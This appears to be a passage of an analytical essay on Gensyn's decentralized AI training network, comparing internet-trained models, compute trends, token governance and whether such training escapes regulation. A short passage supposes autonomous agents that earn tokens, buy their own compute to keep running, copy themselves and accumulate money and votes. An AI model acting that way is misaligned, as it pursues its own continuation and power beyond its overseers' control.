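In the controlled experiment, eight copies of Qwen2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, spent 2,000 rounds on puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Each copy trained on answers to eight questions per round. The total reward was 562 with no sharing, 854 when two of the eight sets of answers came from other models, and 1,093 when four did, which was 94% more than with no sharing. With six, the reward fell to 946 and the models' performance swung up and down. Amico and colleagues think this happened because good models were learning from bad answers and too few fresh answers were entering the pool.

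Sharing may not account for all of the 94% gain. Models in the swarm discarded answers from other models that offered nothing to learn from, such as a set that was entirely wrong, while models training alone had to use every answer they generated. A fairer baseline would have a lone model generate extra answers and discard the useless ones.

The open-network test involved thousands of volunteers with different hardware and models, and a judge run by Gensyn set the questions. After about 175 rounds, Qwen2.5 models in the swarm outperformed those trained alone. The stronger Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well in the swarm as alone. Nodes in this test sampled shared answers without filtering them. Amico and colleagues suspect, but haven't shown, that better selection would help stronger models too.

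RL Swarm can't produce a frontier model in this way. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and Qwen's developers had already paid for that. Each model also has to fit on its owner's machine. A swarm of a thousand laptops produces a thousand slightly better small models. Fielding told Wilser that one could build a "final meta-model" from them, but the SAPO experiments don't include one.

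This also makes Gensyn's total of more than 2 million trained models, which it doesn't define, less impressive. That is about 12 per testnet user, so the total probably includes repeated sessions or many small updates. It may also include two other testnet products, a Minecraft helper and a coding assistant. In late November 2026, Gensyn's documentation still had a notice that no official swarms were running.

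### What others have trained

Other groups have pretrained much larger models over the internet. The last column of this table uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 3 × 10²³ |
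| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 nodes at a time, each with 8 or more B200s | 5 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 3 × 10²² |

The startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1. Its INTELLECT-2 (2025) has 32 billion parameters, but the company started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on practice answers generated by more than 800 nodes. Unlike RL Swarm, that network improved one shared model.

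Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that a large model can be pretrained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each node sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits, and kept the remainder to add to later updates. This cut the traffic by a factor of 146, so the nodes spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, but it did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

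Anyone could join that run, and it didn't need exact replay of the kind Verde provides. A validator checked whether a node's update reduced the model's error on a small sample of data, and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that node than on other data, which exposes copying. These checks take much less computation than repeating the work, but a useful update could still contain a hidden flaw.

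The main barrier to joining was hardware. Cruz says a node with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour and that "almost no one can join". His project, Orion-100B, splits the model into 16 stages, so each participant needs only one GPU. Macrocosmos ran it in five American data centers and stopped after about two days to save money. The run used only a thousandth of Covenant's tokens, so it shows that the system can run with a model of that size but not that it can produce a good one.

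Pluralis-8B comes closest to the network Fielding described. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model into seven stages and compressed the signals between them about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the model still learned almost as well as one trained centrally. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as an H100 cluster. Some central control remained, because a gatekeeper program admitted nodes and assigned them to stages. The training run was also modest enough that about 20 data-center GPUs, each running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could have done it in the same time.

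### The gap to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, and the compute used in frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in five years or slightly more.

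It is doubtful that the trend will continue. Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience 40B, and Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B used far less than either. To stay on the trend, somebody would need to complete a run more than 20 times the size of Covenant-72B's by about the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at frontier scale but doesn't expect decentralized developers to gather enough hardware this decade.

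*GPT@home* is more hopeful because Bitcoin already pays people all over the world to run computers. The Bitcoin network uses about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which the essay puts at roughly a hundred times the consumption of 100,000 H100s. That ratio is about right, but Bitcoin miners use chips built for a single calculation, which can't train a neural network. Electricity use also doesn't measure how much training gets done, because a GPU uses power even while it waits for data. The essay concedes that "not all compute is fungible".

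Its other example, Ethereum, is better because the miners used GPUs, but they didn't have to exchange gradients. The Bitcoin comparison is also dated. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* mentions an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. At full power, the site would use about 10 terawatt-hours a year, so Bitcoin uses only about 14 times as much electricity as this one data center would.

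Epoch AI's own comparison uses the value of the equipment instead. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy roughly one gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for a frontier training run. So payments in tokens can attract hardware on that scale. But Bitcoin pays miners in new coins whether or not anyone wants their calculations, while a compute market eventually needs customers. *GPT@home* itself warns against paying for supply without demand.

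Frontier labs can use all of these methods too. DiLoCo came from Google, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. A lab training across several datacenters would have matching machines and private fiber, and it wouldn't need to check strangers' work. Better low-communication training can't remove the labs' advantage by itself, because it also lets them build bigger models.

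The best reply is that outsiders need the methods more than the big developers do. Epoch AI expects those developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training across many sites. A group without a cluster may have no other way to train a large model. This is a good argument that open models could stay closer to the frontier than they otherwise would, but it does not fully support Fielding's case for an open network that competes with the labs.

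The case for training large models over the internet also depends on cost, which few people have measured properly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) found promising results for models of a few billion parameters, but no clear figures for how costs change as models grow and nodes spread out. Cruz calculates that one copy of Orion-100B needs $20 of hardware an hour, against $50 for a Covenant node. But going by Nvidia's peak speeds, Covenant's eight B200s can do about 3.6 times as much work as Orion's sixteen A100s, so Orion costs more per calculation.

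## Whether an open compute market would limit concentrated power

Fielding expects that power over AI would spread out if a network of strangers' machines could train good models cheaply. That would depend on who owned most of the machines and who controlled the network. Even if the market were open to everyone, a small group could still own most of the machines or control the network.

### The political argument

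When Fielding says people "should have the right to build machine learning technologies", he seems to mean more than legal permission. As a student, he was allowed to train models but couldn't get enough GPUs. The right has little value unless people can buy compute at a reasonable price from a seller who can't turn them away. *Computational Liberty And The Future of AI* (2023), a podcast episode with both founders, discusses the right to build alongside the homestead principle, the idea that people come to own unclaimed things by working on them. One of the host's takeaways is that the advantages of machine learning should be "as accessible as electricity".

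The protocol is supposed to be a seller of compute that can't turn buyers away. In the interview that Sunny transcribed, Fielding hoped it would become like HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, which people use all day without noticing. HTTP has no owner who could cut anybody off. Grieve was blunter about the political aim, saying that no "centralized entity" should be able to control access or turn it off. He said he and Fielding had bonded over free speech, censorship and Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance before they became interested in blockchains.

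Fielding argued that most developers adapt a large company's model and so inherit any bias in its training data, which the company may keep secret. He proposed "to open up the training process to everyone" rather than to make the finished model easier to explain. Anyone could find the jointly trained model through its hash on the blockchain and continue training it with their own data.

A single model needs a single mix of data, and somebody has to choose it. If contributors choose in proportion to their hardware, the model will reflect people who own GPUs, who aren't a representative sample of humanity. For open-1b, Gensyn chose the data itself. Fielding also argues for many personalized models, a theme of *Gensyn's Polar Opposite Architecture vs AI Data Centers*, a 2025 interview by the crypto research firm Delphi Digital. That argument is easier to defend, because people with different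 values wouldn't have to agree on one model.

Fielding doesn't always make the political case for decentralized compute. According to MIT Media Lab's *Decentralized AI Roundtable 2* (2024), he spoke at the roundtable mainly about scale, efficiency and checking work without intermediaries. It was Vincent Weisser of Prime Intellect who warned about one company or country monopolizing advanced AI.

### Regulation, catastrophic risk and agents with money

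Fielding has said little in public about regulation and even less about catastrophic risk. One takeaway from the 2023 episode is that regulation is increasing "the dangerous bias and inequalities of AI", but the host doesn't attribute it to either founder. People who make such claims usually argue that large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff while small ones can't. Fielding's colleague Jeff Amico represented Gensyn in *A Respectful Debate on AI Policy w/ Justin Hendrix and Jeff Amico*, which covers whether to regulate models, data or applications, and how to weigh the freedom of open-source AI against its risks.

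In the 2022 interview, the host asked whether machines that surpass humans were what Elon Musk feared. Grieve answered, mostly by talking about brain-computer interfaces. Fielding came closest to the subject when he mentioned self-driving cars. He said people accept that human drivers have accidents but expect a car's software to be completely reliable, and he predicted that society would learn to live with systems that sometimes fail. This is a sensible view of ordinary accidents, but it doesn't help much with the irreversible failures that people who worry about catastrophe fear.

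Interviewers haven't had much reason to press him. The firm that led his largest funding round, a16z crypto, hosted the April 2026 interview, *Why AI is so centralized*. Gensyn was the presenting partner for the season of Wilser's podcast, The People's AI, in which both founders recorded *Can AI Be Trusted?*

Both founders talk more readily about autonomous agents, programs that pursue a task with little supervision. The a16z crypto episode covers agents with identities on a blockchain. Such an identity is essentially a secret key that lets its holder sign payments. A blockchain checks only the signature and doesn't require a passport as a bank does, so a program can hold and spend money as easily as a person can. An agent might earn tokens by trading forecasts on Delphi and then spend them on the compute it needs to keep running. In Gensyn's launch release, Fielding called Delphi "the first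 system built natively for both humans and AI". In The People's AI's *Building the AI Agent Future*, Grieve joined the discussion of agents that run whole companies, without Fielding.

An open compute market could concentrate power if programs can buy their own computing. A program that can copy itself and trade around the clock might accumulate money faster than most people, and votes too if tokens carry them. If an agent harmed someone while paying for its own computing on a network without an operator, it is also unclear whom the victim would sue.

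### Who would own the hardware

Gensyn argued in its litepaper that a market open to everyone "sidesteps the usual moats that large providers enjoy" and pushes prices down to a fair level. But competition can lower prices without spreading ownership, since the producers with the lowest costs tend to expand. Bitcoin mining, for example, is open to anyone and started on personal computers, but within a few years it had moved to warehouses of specialized chips, usually near cheap electricity.

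By a rough calculation, gamers could undercut the price of renting a data-center chip, because they bought their cards for games and only need to cover the electricity. At Nvidia's peak speeds and power ratings, 10²¹ operations would take about 760 kilowatt-hours on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and about 200 on an H100, a data-center chip. If electricity costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour at home and 6 cents at an industrial site, the gamer would pay about $230 for electricity and the data center about $12. Renting the H100 for the same work at $3 an hour would cost about $840.

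However, a cloud company with idle H100s has also already paid for its hardware, and it can cut its price much further than the gamer. The gamer's advantage also applies only to cards people already own for other reasons. Anyone who buys machines to rent them out is running a small data center, and a large one is usually cheaper per chip.

The large training runs so far give mixed evidence on whether an open compute market would limit concentrated power. Covenant-72B needed data-center hardware, while Pluralis-8B, a much smaller run, used mostly consumer cards.

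One company can control how hardware is used even when many people own it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a plan to use the idle graphics cards in gaming PCs, possibly in return for rewards. Thousands of people would own the chips, but Microsoft could still decide what to train on them and keep the model. Microsoft or a frontier lab could also rent compute on an open market, with far more money than most other buyers.

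Compute is only one of the labs' advantages, and cheap GPU time doesn't give a newcomer the others. Gensyn acknowledged in its litepaper that limited access to data and labels (the correct answers people attach to training examples) also holds machine learning back, and that its protocol addresses only compute. Labs also employ many of the most experienced researchers, and companies like Google and Microsoft can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of existing customers.

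The academic survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* raises a similar doubt about the whole sector, without singling out Gensyn. It found that, beyond payments, "it remains unclear how else decentralization concretely affects these products and markets" (quoted in Jones 2026, *Crypto Promoters Say Blockchain Is the Future of AI*). In some of the markets the survey examined, a blockchain handles payment while a central company still sets prices.

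Brukhman (2026) is more optimistic. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, he thinks the usual description of a race between the United States and China leaves out a third competitor. He has a stake in the outcome because he runs CoinFund, which invested in Gensyn.

An open market would probably help people with modest resources most. A university group that owns one GPU could rent fifty for a week, an option Fielding lacked as a student. That could let many more people build small and medium-sized models, even if the same few companies kept building the largest.

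### Who controls Gensyn

Fielding said in 2022 that the network's token would serve "purely technical purposes", such as deposits and rewards. By the public sale in December 2025, the Gensyn Foundation was describing governance as one of its uses. An anonymous reviewer for the site Own Your Mind, writing in April 2026, set out how Gensyn divided the tokens:

| Holder | Share | When the tokens unlock |
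|---|---|---|
| Community treasury | 40.4% | A fifth at launch, the rest over 36 months |
| Investors | 29.6% | Over 24 months, after a 12-month wait |
| Team | 25% | Over 24 months, after a 12-month wait |
| Public sale | 3% | At launch, or after 12 months for American buyers |
| Testnet participants | 2% | At launch |

If every token carried one vote, investors and the team would together have 54.6% of the votes. The treasury belongs to the community in name, but the Foundation controls it. If the Foundation abstained, investors and the team would have about 92% of the remaining votes.

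The balance was different at launch because the investors' and team's tokens were still locked. According to Binance, 13.08% of the supply was in circulation. The first fifth of the treasury made up 8.08 percentage points of that, so the Foundation started with about 62% of the unlocked tokens. The waiting period for investors and the team ends around April 2027. If they sell then, the tokens would spread more widely, although mostly among people with money to invest.

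Gensyn's 2022 plan gave the Foundation an elected council that would act on public proposals and votes. The first members were to be "tightly mapped" to the company's core staff and the early community so that the protocol could develop quickly. The council would become more decentralized later, but Gensyn set no date for this. The Own Your Mind reviewer, who is critical of Gensyn, wrote that Gensyn Limited still controlled every protocol decision, that Fielding and Grieve were its only directors, and that there was no community voting. The review predates the mainnet, so the arrangements may have changed. Young networks often begin this way because somebody has to fix bugs fast, but users have to trust the company until it hands over control.

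A few people may also be able to shut down Gensyn's blockchain. Binance lists it as built with the OP Stack, a standard kit for layer 2 networks. In an undated talk, *Real state of L2s*, Kiepuszewski said that almost every OP Stack chain except the two leading ones lacked a proof system, the mechanism that lets Ethereum check a chain's results. Chains without one rely on a "multisig", a small group of people whose joint signatures can approve changes. He wasn't talking about Gensyn, but the Own Your Mind reviewer found that Gensyn hadn't disclosed who operates its chain, and thought the team could in theory pause or alter its contracts.

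Users have some protection if they can leave. Gensyn released RL Swarm under a license that lets anybody copy the code and start their own swarm. But RepOps is proprietary, so a rival network would have to write a replacement before it could offer the same kind of verification.

### Openly released models

People can also use powerful AI without training it. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, adapt it and keep using it after the company stops supporting it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Open release is a much stronger check on the leading labs than decentralized training, whose strongest result, Covenant-72B, roughly matches an open model from 2023.

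The weakness of relying on openly released models is that it depends on the generosity of a few companies. A company can't take back the copies it has already released, but it can keep its next model to itself, and then the gap between public and private models starts to grow. A government could also forbid further releases. Decentralized training would offer some protection, because a community that can train its own models doesn't need companies to release theirs. That protection would be small at present, because models trained this way are still far behind.

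Gensyn's lead investor, a16z, also supports open release. In a16z's interview *Ben Horowitz*, the firm's co-founder argues that open source is critical for security and competition, and discusses what might happen if a handful of labs came to dominate. Open models would bring customers to Gensyn even if it never trained a large model itself, because people would need GPUs to run them. The compute market would then be useful but have little influence over what the models are like.

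### Oversight without an owner

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators are interested in compute. Governments can detect, measure and restrict access to large amounts of it, and only a few companies make the advanced chips. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy or hide. A rule can therefore require a developer to test a model once its training run passes a certain size. Such a rule works best when only a few companies have clusters that large.

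Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warned in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that newer training methods could make runs harder to detect and shut down. They were writing about the technology in general rather than Gensyn. If a company trains a model across several of its own datacenters, a regulator can still contact that company. It is much less clear who has to run the safety tests, and who must stop if the results are bad, when the hardware belongs to thousands of owners in dozens of countries.

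Another problem is that nobody can withdraw a model once strangers around the world have copies. If a lab discovers that its closed model can help someone build a weapon, it can take the model offline for everybody. Grieve wanted a network that no central authority could turn off, and critics worry about that property. It protects dissidents from hostile governments, but it also prevents responsible governments from stopping dangerous training runs.

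Openly released models already can't be withdrawn, though, and they are far more capable than any model from a decentralized run. The main difference with decentralized training is that it leaves no identifiable developer whom a government could require to test the model before release.

Supporters can reply that the runs are still too small to matter much. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B took. This gap gives regulators some time. But better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a run of a size that is harmless today may not be harmless later.

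Another reply is that these projects are often more open than the labs. They recruit participants in public, and some publish their data and code, so officials can easily monitor them. However, the organizers choose to be this open, and the technology does not require a less cooperative group to do the same.

Gensyn's best contribution may be verification. A developer that trains a model the way Gensyn trained open-1b could give a regulator the records, and the regulator could replay any step to confirm which data went in and how much computation the run took. At present a regulator mostly has to believe what a lab reports. Verification doesn't require decentralization, because a frontier lab could keep its model secret and give only the regulator access. It would help most with developers who agree to cooperate, and the slowdown that Gensyn measured would discourage many of them.

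*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that spend the most on AI research and development, instead of basing rules on the size of a training run. This would work well for OpenAI or Google, wherever they put their chips, but it would miss a network where no participant spends much. Kryś and colleagues point out that export controls on chips would still matter there, because even a network with no owner needs hardware. They also count the chance to reduce harmful concentrations of power as a benefit of decentralized AI, which is the part of Fielding's case that his critics accept most readily.
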